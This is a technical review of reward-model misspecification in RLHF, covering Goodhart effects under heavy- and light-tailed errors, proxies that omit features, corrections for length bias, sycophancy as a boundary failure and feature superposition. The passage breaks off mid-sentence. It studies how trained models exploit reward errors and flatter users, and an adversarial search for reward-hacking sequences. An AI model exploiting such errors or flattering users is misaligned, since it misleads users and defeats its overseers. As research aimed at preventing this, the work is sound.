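They also show that the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected responses tends to zero as the threshold rises, even when true value keeps increasing. They call this benign Goodhart. In the first row of the table, the correlation is 0.45 over all responses but only about 0.1 among those scoring above 10. A correlation near zero among the best-scoring responses therefore doesn't mean that further selection is useless.

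Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example is less benign. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it cannot fall below zero, and the error tends to be large when true value is small. The error's density falls as $1/x^b$, so a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. For a smallest possible error of 1 and a high threshold $m$, they find

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{1}{m^{\,b-1}}$$

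At a threshold of 100, average true value is about $10^{-4}$ when $b = 3$ and $10^{-8}$ when $b = 5$. Independent heavy-tailed error would leave it at its starting value of 1. With this dependence, it falls to the minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

### Tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

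Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and would raise its average score by less than 0.03. Choosing high-scoring responses from ordinary samples would raise the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

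This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for these two models, although the search covered only a tiny share of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The evidence is also about the proxy rather than the error, but Kwa and colleagues reason that a light-tailed proxy suggests that true value and error are both light-tailed, since two heavy tails would rarely cancel.

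The measurements are hard to reconcile with a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that optimising small reward models for too long lowers true value. This should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

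Capping the reward could address a problem caused by the tails, but Kwa and colleagues note that it can create a new error. A trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. A cap also would not help in the normal example, where true value starts falling well before the scores become extreme.

### Whether the proxy contains the true value

A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, objected that writing $U = V + X$ suggests the true value $V$ is present everywhere in the proxy $U$ and the error $X$ merely disturbs it. In a real misspecification, the commenter expected the true value to disappear from the proxy entirely.

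The objection continues that the difference between any two functions, $U$ and $V$, can be called the error. But where $U$ is at its maximum, this error is much more likely to be large than $V$ is, so it cannot be independent of $V$. On this view, the reward model is a separate function whose agreement with true value on the training data is in some sense a coincidence, and the two are basically unrelated away from that data.

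The normal formula also covers this case. If $U$ and $V$ are unrelated and each has variance 1, the error has variance 2 and a correlation of −0.71 with true value. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds nothing to expected true value. The proxy still equals true value plus error, but only because the error cancels the true value.

The respondent was presumably Thomas Kwa, since they had earlier mentioned proving theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas. The respondent concedes that independence is an extremely strong assumption and probably the biggest weakness of the work, but defends the sum by arguing that the error has a natural meaning in two cases. The proxy may omit some terms of the true value, for instance because they matter only outside the training data, or it may add terms of its own, such as ways to trick the overseer. The respondent also rejects the comparison with arbitrary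 functions, arguing that developers train the proxy to approximate true value, so the two agree because of features in the data and not by coincidence.

Each view describes some real errors. A fixed bonus for length is an added term, as in the reply. Rewarding agreement with the user is closer to the critic's case, because how well agreement tracks true value in training depends on how often the users in the data were right.

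An error with a natural meaning can still depend on the true value. Suppose true value is $A + B$ and the proxy measures only $A$. The error is then $-B$, the negative of part of the true value. This is harmless if $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, since each extra point of proxy reward still adds an expected point of true value. If $B$ tends to fall as $A$ rises, true value increases by less, and it decreases once $B$ falls by more than a point for each point of $A$.

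The reply ends with the hope that independence could be weakened to unbiasedness, meaning that errors average zero at every level of true value. Drake Thomas (2023) had presented an early version of the theorems in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* In comments on it, Thomas said that writing the proxy as true value plus error was largely a choice of notation. Thomas also expected similar results to hold if errors were light-tailed at each level of true value.

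A counterexample by Kwa and colleagues refutes the simplest versions of both ideas. In it, true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Responses with true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with mean zero and variance 4, and all other responses have no error. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every level of true value. But average true value does not grow without limit as the score threshold rises, because extremely high scores come almost entirely from responses with true value between −1 and 1, the only ones with errors.

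Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because responses at the top of the mediocre range need the least error to pass a high threshold. If instead only responses with true value between −2 and −1 have errors, the limit is −1, which is below the starting average of 0.

### Proxies that leave something out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a model in which the proxy includes only some of the features that determine true utility. The philosopher Sven Neth describes and criticises this model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, a state of the world consists of $n$ features, such as happiness and beauty, and true utility increases with each of them. Every feature has a lower bound, and resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually requires reducing another.

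In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lower bound, because reducing an omitted feature frees resources for features the proxy includes. Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, which cannot fall below zero and are subject to the resource limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$. Both features start at 3, so true utility is 6. Optimising the proxy raises $x$ to about 4.25 and lowers $y$ to 0, so true utility falls to about 4.25.

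In the earlier notation, the error is $-y$, which depends on true utility because the two features compete for the same resources. This dependence doesn't require any assumption about tails. As with the cleaning robot, the proxy has no unwanted term to subtract, and the missing feature may be something nobody knows how to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed compactness as a general condition under which optimising the proxy eventually does harm. Ignoring the features' lower bounds, the states that the resource limit allows and that have true utility above any given level must form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

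The compactness condition is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound of some omitted feature is low enough. If both features in the example start at 2, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the proxy ignores $y$. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. For example, passing $x + y$ through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so proxy optimisation still reaches the same bad state, but compactness no longer holds.

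Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. The proxy's optimum then cannot be the true optimum, though it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Optimising the proxy then eventually leads to a worse state than doing nothing.

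Actual Balance describes the worry better, and it uses only the ranking of states. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it directly states that losing the omitted feature would outweigh any gain elsewhere. Whether this is true of a particular reward model is an empirical question. As Neth acknowledges, the results also concern only the long run and don't show how much optimisation is safe.

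Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the features to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive, while the other features stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring true utility, and that anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest approach: stop when true utility starts to fall, then build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down.

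### What holds without independence

Kwa and colleagues' existence result for heavy-tailed proxies still holds, because it does not assume independence. So does the limit on how far a light-tailed true value can move for a given KL divergence. If true value is normal with standard deviation 1, its average can rise or fall by at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, or 2 points at 2 nats, whatever the errors are like. The KL penalty therefore limits the benefit from a good proxy as much as the damage from a bad one.

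If the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size for any response, choosing the response with the highest proxy score loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. In the worst case, the proxy scores the best response $\varepsilon$ too low and the chosen one $\varepsilon$ too high. This guarantee requires the error bound to hold for every response the model could produce, which testing a sample cannot establish.

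The assurance that light-tailed errors are harmless does not survive. What replaces it is a condition on covariance. For the exact RLHF solution, provided the averages are finite,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(U, V)$$

where both sides refer to the responses of the model trained with that $\beta$. Weakening the penalty a little raises true value if proxy and true value are positively correlated among the responses the model now gives, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. In the normal example this covariance never changes, so the first step of training already shows the direction of all the others. In general it changes as the model does, and a test on a fixed set of responses cannot settle its later sign.

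The counterexample with errors only between −2 and −1 shows such a change. At the start, the proxy and true value have a covariance of 1, the same as if the proxy were perfect. As the penalty weakens, average true value rises from 0 to about 0.7 at $\beta = 1$, then falls to about −0.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and approaches −1.

Partly correcting a reward model can therefore make the results of training worse. Suppose a reward model begins with independent errors of variance 4 on all responses. At $\beta = 0.5$, training on it raises average true value by 2. A developer then removes the error from every response except those with true value between −2 and −1. The corrected reward model has no error on 86% of the starting model's responses and the same error as before on the rest, but training on it with the same $\beta$ lowers average true value by 0.6.

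## Shortcuts that partly track real quality

Developers usually correct a reward model by picking a shortcut, a feature that predicts the score in training but isn't what they meant to reward, and making the score depend on it less. This is safe if the feature is unrelated to quality, but length and agreement are partly related to it. Earlier research on text classifiers distinguished between these two kinds of feature, which helped to explain why some corrections worked and others did damage.

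### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by how changing them would affect the correct label. In a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, the director's name is irrelevant because the review would be positive whoever the director was. They contrast this with the word "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence describes a differential that adds up to a hefty sum over time. "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but with "not" blanked out, nobody can tell whether the second sentence contradicts the first.

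Researchers have called two kinds of feature spurious because classifiers rely on them too much. Some are irrelevant to the correct label, such as the director's name when a classifier judges whether a film review is positive. Others are relevant but don't determine the label on their own. For example, people paid to write contradictions often just negate the sentence they are given, so a classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not". A perfect classifier would still need the "not" to work out what the sentence means.

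Two probabilities make this precise. Write $Y(X=x)$ for the label an example would have if someone set the feature $X$ to the value $x$. The probability of necessity starts from examples that have the feature and the label $y$, and asks how often the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \;\big|\; X = x,\ Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency starts from examples that have neither, and asks how often adding the feature would produce the label:

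$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \;\big|\; X \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, which makes it a necessary feature: a correct judgement must use it, but it doesn't settle the judgement alone. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples, then relabelled the results by hand. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a punctuation mark. These figures are rough because there were so few examples, but the gap between the first two and the third is large.

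By the definition of sufficiency, agreeing with the user can count as fully sufficient for a good response even though agreeing with a mistaken user is always bad. Suppose a response is good if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with a user who is wrong, and bad otherwise. Agreement then has a necessity of 1, because any good response that agrees would become bad if it disagreed. Its sufficiency is also 1, because the bad responses that disagree all occur when the user is right, and agreeing would make them good. The two probabilities can therefore show that a feature matters without showing that its effect reverses.

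### Balancing and deletion

A common remedy for a shortcut is to balance the training data so that the feature the shortcut relies on no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues examined this by training the language model RoBERTa-large on one group of sentence pairs and testing it on another, with the labels equally common in each group. When the groups differed only in whether the second sentence ended in "!!", the model did about equally well on both. When they differed in word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially where the second sentence followed logically from the first.

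Overlap had not predicted the label in training, so correlation can't explain this failure. The two groups require different knowledge. Synonyms are enough to infer a cold "entire week" from a cold "whole week", but inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires facts about Canada. Balancing still tends to help with necessary features, because it gives more weight to rare combinations such as double negatives. But it makes the model's performance independent of a feature only when that feature is irrelevant.

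The other remedy is to delete the feature from the network's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, which trains a simple classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction that classifier relies on, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the classifiers became much worse at detecting word overlap. Accuracy on the main task fell sharply at the same point, most of all for high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first. Deleting the punctuation mark hardly affected accuracy.

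This is because a necessary feature affects the label in combination with other features. A network can't represent "not good" without also representing "not". In an artificial task, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or the symbol 2 appeared somewhere, but not both. Adding or removing the symbol 2 therefore always flips the label, even when the two are uncorrelated. Small networks trained on this task kept the symbol easy to detect however weakly it correlated with the label.

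The same pattern appeared in the language data. On a measure of how easily a simple classifier can extract a feature, balancing the data reduced the score for the punctuation mark from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for word overlap at about 3.5. Two other training methods, which give less weight to examples the shortcut already predicts, hardly changed the punctuation score. So correcting the training data doesn't reliably erase even an irrelevant feature.

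Over-reliance on a necessary feature is also hard to measure. To test whether a model relies on word overlap alone, a tester has to keep the overlap high and change something else, and the model may fail because it doesn't understand what was changed. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94% of high-overlap pairs without entailment from its usual dataset, but only 56% of such pairs from a test set built with harder grammar. A test that pairs long good answers with long bad ones has the same weakness, since a reward model can fail it by missing the flaws in the bad ones.

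### What replaces a deleted feature

Deleting a feature can do harm even if the other features contain all of its information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a model that has too little data to determine all its weights. Suppose the right answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and the only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so that $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Among the weights that fit this example, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

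Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. With it, the model puts 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, this gives $z_2$ an effective weight of $\alpha$, although $z_2$ never varied in training. Deleting the shortcut therefore makes the model worse if $\alpha$ is 1.5, which is closer than 0 to the true weight of 2, and better if $\alpha$ is −1, which is farther away. Both values of $\alpha$ are consistent with the training data.

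When a model uses two shortcuts, deleting one also shifts some of its weight to the other. In another example by Khani and Liang, the model divides a total weight of 2 equally among one real feature and two shortcuts, so each gets 2/3. Deleting one shortcut raises the other's weight to 1.

Their experiments on real data show both effects, though the second is small. They trained a network on 1,000 celebrity photos to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. Deleting the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 84% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33% to 59% for people wearing only earrings. Deleting a different shortcut, hair colour, made the network slightly more vulnerable to earrings. With the earrings feature set to the worst value for each photo, accuracy was 68.5% before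 the deletion and 66.7% after.

These losses are partly due to the small training set. In a test with handwritten digits, the loss from deletion shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the lost accuracy by using unlabelled photos to train a network without the shortcut to copy the predictions of one that had it.

Later experiments on reward models have found similar shifts, though not every time. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) corrected for length in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, using either a fixed penalty per character or the calibration method of Huang and colleagues. They then trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on GRM's choices. Its responses averaged 0.50 exclamation marks without a correction, 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 with the calibration.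 With a larger reward model, FsfairX, neither correction increased the average.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained reward models on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared more often in preferred answers. They then tested the models on pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. An uncorrected model was right 82.6% of the time, and a model trained to ignore the phrase was right 88.6% of the time. A model trained to ignore both the phrase and length was right only 84.4% of the time, so the two corrections were not independent. The model may have gone back to relying on the phrase when it could rely less on length, or the two penalties may have competed during training.

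### Why longer answers win

Length is a harder case than earrings, because a longer answer can be better for exactly the reason that it is longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the reasons. They study win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, with GPT-4 as the main judge and the author of the reference answers. They assume that the quality of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum:

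$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, and usually grows with length.

To vary desirability, they asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic, or full of unrelated details, and for others that were especially logical or relevant. They kept the average entropy close to that of ordinary answers. The undesirable answers won well under half of their comparisons, and the desirable ones won more than half. They also tested an answer pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The repeated answer won less than half the time, so length alone did not improve an answer's chances when GPT-4 was the judge.

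To vary information mass, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers and gave no instructions about desirability. Detailed answers won 66% of comparisons and concise ones 16%. With human judges, the figures were 62% and 11%, so people also disliked the concise answers. This half of the experiment is weaker because they didn't measure desirability, and a request for detail may also lead a model to answer more accurately.

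Neither experiment tests whether the two parts add together. That would require the four-score test, with concise and detailed versions of both logical and illogical answers. Hu and colleagues' summary suggests that the parts would not add, since they find that more information raises the win rate when nothing makes the answer undesirable, and more detail probably doesn't improve a toxic answer.

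Hu and colleagues also found that subtracting the effect of length can move scores away from human judgement. They used the AlpacaEval benchmark, which has a length-controlled win rate that removes the estimated contribution of length. The concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35%, compared with 11% when people judged them. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic had a rate of 49%, compared with 67% when people judged them. Hu and colleagues instead propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length, which brought GPT-4's results to within about one percentage point of people's. This avoids having to estimate the effect of length, but it measures how good an answer is for its length and can't show whether a shorter one would have been better.

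### What length corrections cost

The same problem arises when developers build the correction into a reward model. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They tested two existing corrections. One balances the training data by length. The other, ODIN, trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output. Both removed most of the correlation between score and length, but they lowered accuracy from 62% to 59% and 58% respectively.

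Bu and colleagues report that failures on "length-sensitive" data rose from 19% to 44% with balancing and 45% with ODIN. This group includes every comparison in which people chose the longer answer, whatever their reason, not just those where the question called for a long answer. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make almost no mistakes there, so any successful correction would cause some increase in failures. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of damage. Their figures imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of comparisons, so the corrected reward models were no more accurate overall than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

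Bu and colleagues then let the value of length depend on the question:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score, and $p$ is a weight that the network predicts from the prompt alone. This correction raised accuracy to 63%, slightly above the uncorrected model. With two other base models, it did better than both older corrections but slightly worse than no correction. The product $p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$ is an interaction, so the most accurate of the three corrections is not a plain sum. But since $p$ depends only on the prompt, it can't give length less weight for a wrong answer than for a right answer to the same question.

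The damage also affected the language models trained on these rewards. Training with the balanced reward model produced answers less than half as long as training with the uncorrected one, and shorter than before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged the uncorrected model's answers better in 45% of comparisons and the balanced model's better in 25%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers, which would exaggerate the difference.

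The table shows how the trade-off varies in more recent results, giving the percentage of comparisons each reward model judged correctly. For the last two studies, the columns refer to the more polished answer on the RM-Bench benchmark, where polish includes both length and formatting.

| Reward model and correction | Longer or more polished answer is better | Longer or more polished answer is worse | Overall |
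|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues: none | 80.6 | 35.8 | 62.2 |
| Balanced data | 55.7 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Prompt-dependent length | 69.5 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| Zhao, Cai and colleagues, Gemma2-9B: none | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Fitted length curve | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX: none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
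| Neuron intervention | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues: none | 89.0 | 39.9 | 67.3 |
| Information penalty on length | 88.7 | 44.3 | 68.4 |

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to the relation between length and score, then train the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with that curve. They argue that the lower accuracy in the first column is not a loss, because the uncorrected model got many of those comparisons right based on length rather than content. Language models trained with the corrected reward model also won more comparisons against a common reference, even without an adjustment for length, which supports their argument for their data. But they acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and that preference may not be independent of length.

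The size of the trade-off also depends on the test. On RM-Bench, the calibration method lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 29 percentage points when the polished answer was better and raised it by 30 when the polished answer was worse. On RewardBench, the same method lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than 2 points when the longer answer was better and raised it by 8 when the longer answer was worse, which increased overall accuracy from 87% to 90%.

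Shinoda and colleagues designed their own method, CIRM, to avoid the trade-off. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, or words copied from the question, and fixes them at their median values. This changes fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons. On FsfairX, CIRM didn't reduce performance when the polished answer was better, but it also didn't improve performance when the polished answer was worse. When FsfairX chose preferred answers for training, it picked the longer one 63% of the time both with and without CIRM, so the method had avoided the trade-off by hardly changing how the model treated length.

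CIRM altered more neurons in GRM, where it lost half a point in one column and gained two in the other. Language models trained on its choices improved modestly. Li, Cheng and colleagues' training penalty did better, gaining 4 points and losing less than 1, but the correlation between score and length only fell from 0.48 to 0.42. So far, the corrections that lose the fewest points have also left most of the dependence on length in place. Scale has not removed the problem either. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, which led RewardBench in December 2025, scored 93% and 52% on the two RM-Bench columns.

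### Useful length and padding

Part of an answer's length is useful and part is padding, so perhaps developers should correct the reward model only for padding rather than for length as a whole. If a developer could measure the two parts separately, this would be an improvement, just as "agrees with a true claim" is a better feature than "agrees".

Entropy does not measure whether the details in an answer are useful. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, answers full of unrelated details had about the same entropy as ordinary answers but won far less often. A detail's usefulness depends on the question, whether the detail is true, and what the reader already knows.

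Whether a passage is padding also depends on the rest of the answer, which makes the split ambiguous even for someone with perfect judgement. Suppose an answer explains the same point twice, equally well. The answer is worth 1 with either explanation or both, and 0 without them. The test for additivity gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 rather than 0, so the value of the answer isn't the sum of the values of its passages. One explanation's worth of the answer is padding, but either explanation could count as the padding. Each has a necessity of zero while the other is present, so deleting every passage with zero necessity would delete both.

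To learn the difference between useful text and padding, a reward model needs comparisons that vary one and hold the other fixed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses designed to isolate content quality from verbosity. A person or another model still has to judge whether a shortened answer has lost anything that matters, so a finer split can reduce the error but is only as accurate as those judgements.

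### Sycophancy as a boundary failure

For agreement, some researchers doubt that there is a separate bad ingredient to find. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that sycophancy is a failure to keep the boundary between two things that developers want: social alignment, which includes politeness, empathy and rapport, and epistemic integrity, which means staying with the evidence and correcting the user when necessary. They classify a response as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

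- The user has expressed a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, openly or by implication.
- The response moves towards it, for example by agreeing, praising, or leaving a premise unexamined.
- This move makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for example by dropping a needed correction or caveat.

Good conduct can also meet the first two conditions. A model meets both when it comforts a distressed user or changes its answer because the user has pointed out a real mistake. Only the third condition, which concerns how the response relates to the evidence, separates these cases from sycophancy. The same encouraging sentence can be kind in one conversation and misleading in another, so no list of phrases or behaviours will identify the part to remove.

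The boundary account is broader than the measure used by Shapira and colleagues, which counts only endorsement of false positions. A response can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for instance if it praises a business plan and omits the main risk. This covers more of what people complain about, but it makes the third condition harder to judge. The evidence that annotators can apply it consistently is thin, since the paper reports only a 48-item pilot, which it calls preliminary.

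The account also suggests that some rewards could be corrected by reweighting a part instead of deleting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model gives 1.2 points for rapport and 1 point for honesty. When a user is mistaken, agreeing earns 1.2 and correcting them earns 1, so a model trained on this reward learns to agree. When a grieving user has said nothing false, a kind and honest answer earns 2.2 and a cold but honest one earns 1. The reward is a simple sum of two parts, but both are intended. Deleting the rapport part would stop the false agreement but also remove the reward for kindness. Lowering its weight to 0.8 would make correcting the mistaken user score 0.2 higher than agreeing, and the kind answer would still score 0.8 higher than the cold one.

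Real conversations are messier than this example, and one weight is unlikely to suit all of them. But the example shows that even when a reward splits exactly into parts, there may be no part that should be subtracted.

Li, Barry and colleagues define sycophancy by its effects in a conversation, which leaves open how a network produces it. Deference against the evidence might have its own component in the network or share one with warranted agreement. Only experiments on the network's internals can distinguish these possibilities.

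## How networks store features that overlap

To find out whether deference has its own component in a network, researchers need to know how networks store features. When a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A common hypothesis, set out by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that each feature of the text corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the activations are a weighted sum of those directions:

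$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of a feature such as "written in French", and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The next layer can read a feature by taking the inner product $w_i \cdot h$, which measures how far the activations extend along that direction. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, each reading depends on only one feature, and removing a feature leaves the others unchanged. But a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. Storing more features than that is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap.

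### Sharing dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The recovery step ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

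A simple case is three equally important, equally rare features in a plane. The best arrangement is three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so there is no error. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference.

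Interference does little harm when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only 0.7%. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, the chance that two features appear together shrinks with the square of their frequency. The network therefore gains a third feature and makes errors on few inputs.

Now suppose that a developer wants to remove feature 1 and does so by projection, which subtracts from the activations whatever part lies along $w_1$. This changes the other directions too. Feature 2 is now stored as

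$$w_2' = w_2 - (w_2 \cdot w_1)\,w_1 = w_2 + 0.5\,w_1$$

and its reading along its own direction falls from 1 to

$$w_2 \cdot w_2' = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$$

The projection does more damage to inputs that contain both feature 2 and feature 3. The three directions add up to zero, so $w_2 + w_3 = -w_1$, and the projection deletes the whole activation. The readings for both features drop from 0.5 to 0, even though the feature the developer wanted to remove was absent.

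Projecting out one direction leaves a feature with $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of its reading, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A wide layer has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Removing one direction with a cosine of 0.05 to a wanted feature lowers the feature's reading by only 0.25%, but removing 100 such directions that are perpendicular to one another lowers it by 25%.

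### Crowding and related meaning

The three features in the triangle are unrelated, and their directions overlap only because a plane can hold just two perpendicular directions. Directions can also overlap because the features represent related concepts.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found this kind of overlap in the tables of word vectors that language models use at the start of processing text. They built 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between pairs of opposites. Many pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers compared these cosines with a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on the same scales. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two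 directions and the correlation between people's ratings had a correlation of 0.76, so the overlap largely follows human associations.

Overlap between related features can also help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, so "December" in a passage raised the output for "Christmas". The networks barely recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improved its recovery.

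How much this overlap helps depends on the correlations in the training data, and Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap fits less well when new data have different correlations. If thoroughness and correctness went together in a reward model's training data and their directions came to overlap, the model would score correctness partly by thoroughness. It would then overrate thorough answers that are wrong.

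Retraining the network is one way to distinguish the two causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test of this using ten small models for each kind of data. When the features were uncorrelated, the pattern of angles between them had an average correlation of about 0.17 from one model to the next. When all the features shared a correlation structure, the average was between 0.80 and 0.92. So an overlap that recurs across training runs probably reflects the data, while one that changes is more likely to come from crowding.

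Overlap from crowding carries no information about the features, so a developer can separate the directions without losing anything, for instance by widening the layer. Widening may not separate features that overlap because they are related. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, clusters of related words weakened as the layer grew but came back when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

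Forcing related directions apart seems to distort them. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the word vectors. Whitening reduces the side effects of editing one direction, but it lowered the average correlation between the model's word scores and human ratings by about 20%.

That loss shows that the overlap held information about how people rate words, but not that a reward model should use it. When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the word "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated the word as kinder. People make the same association, but a developer may not want a reward model to score an answer as more honest because it is well presented. The developer has to decide which associations should count, since measuring the angles between directions can't determine this.

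### A scorecard of features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering features from crowded activations. It is a second, smaller network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, and the $f_i$ are their strengths, which cannot be negative and are mostly zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions at a time.

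Since a reward model's score is usually $v \cdot h$ plus a constant, with fixed weights $v$, replacing $h$ with the sum above gives

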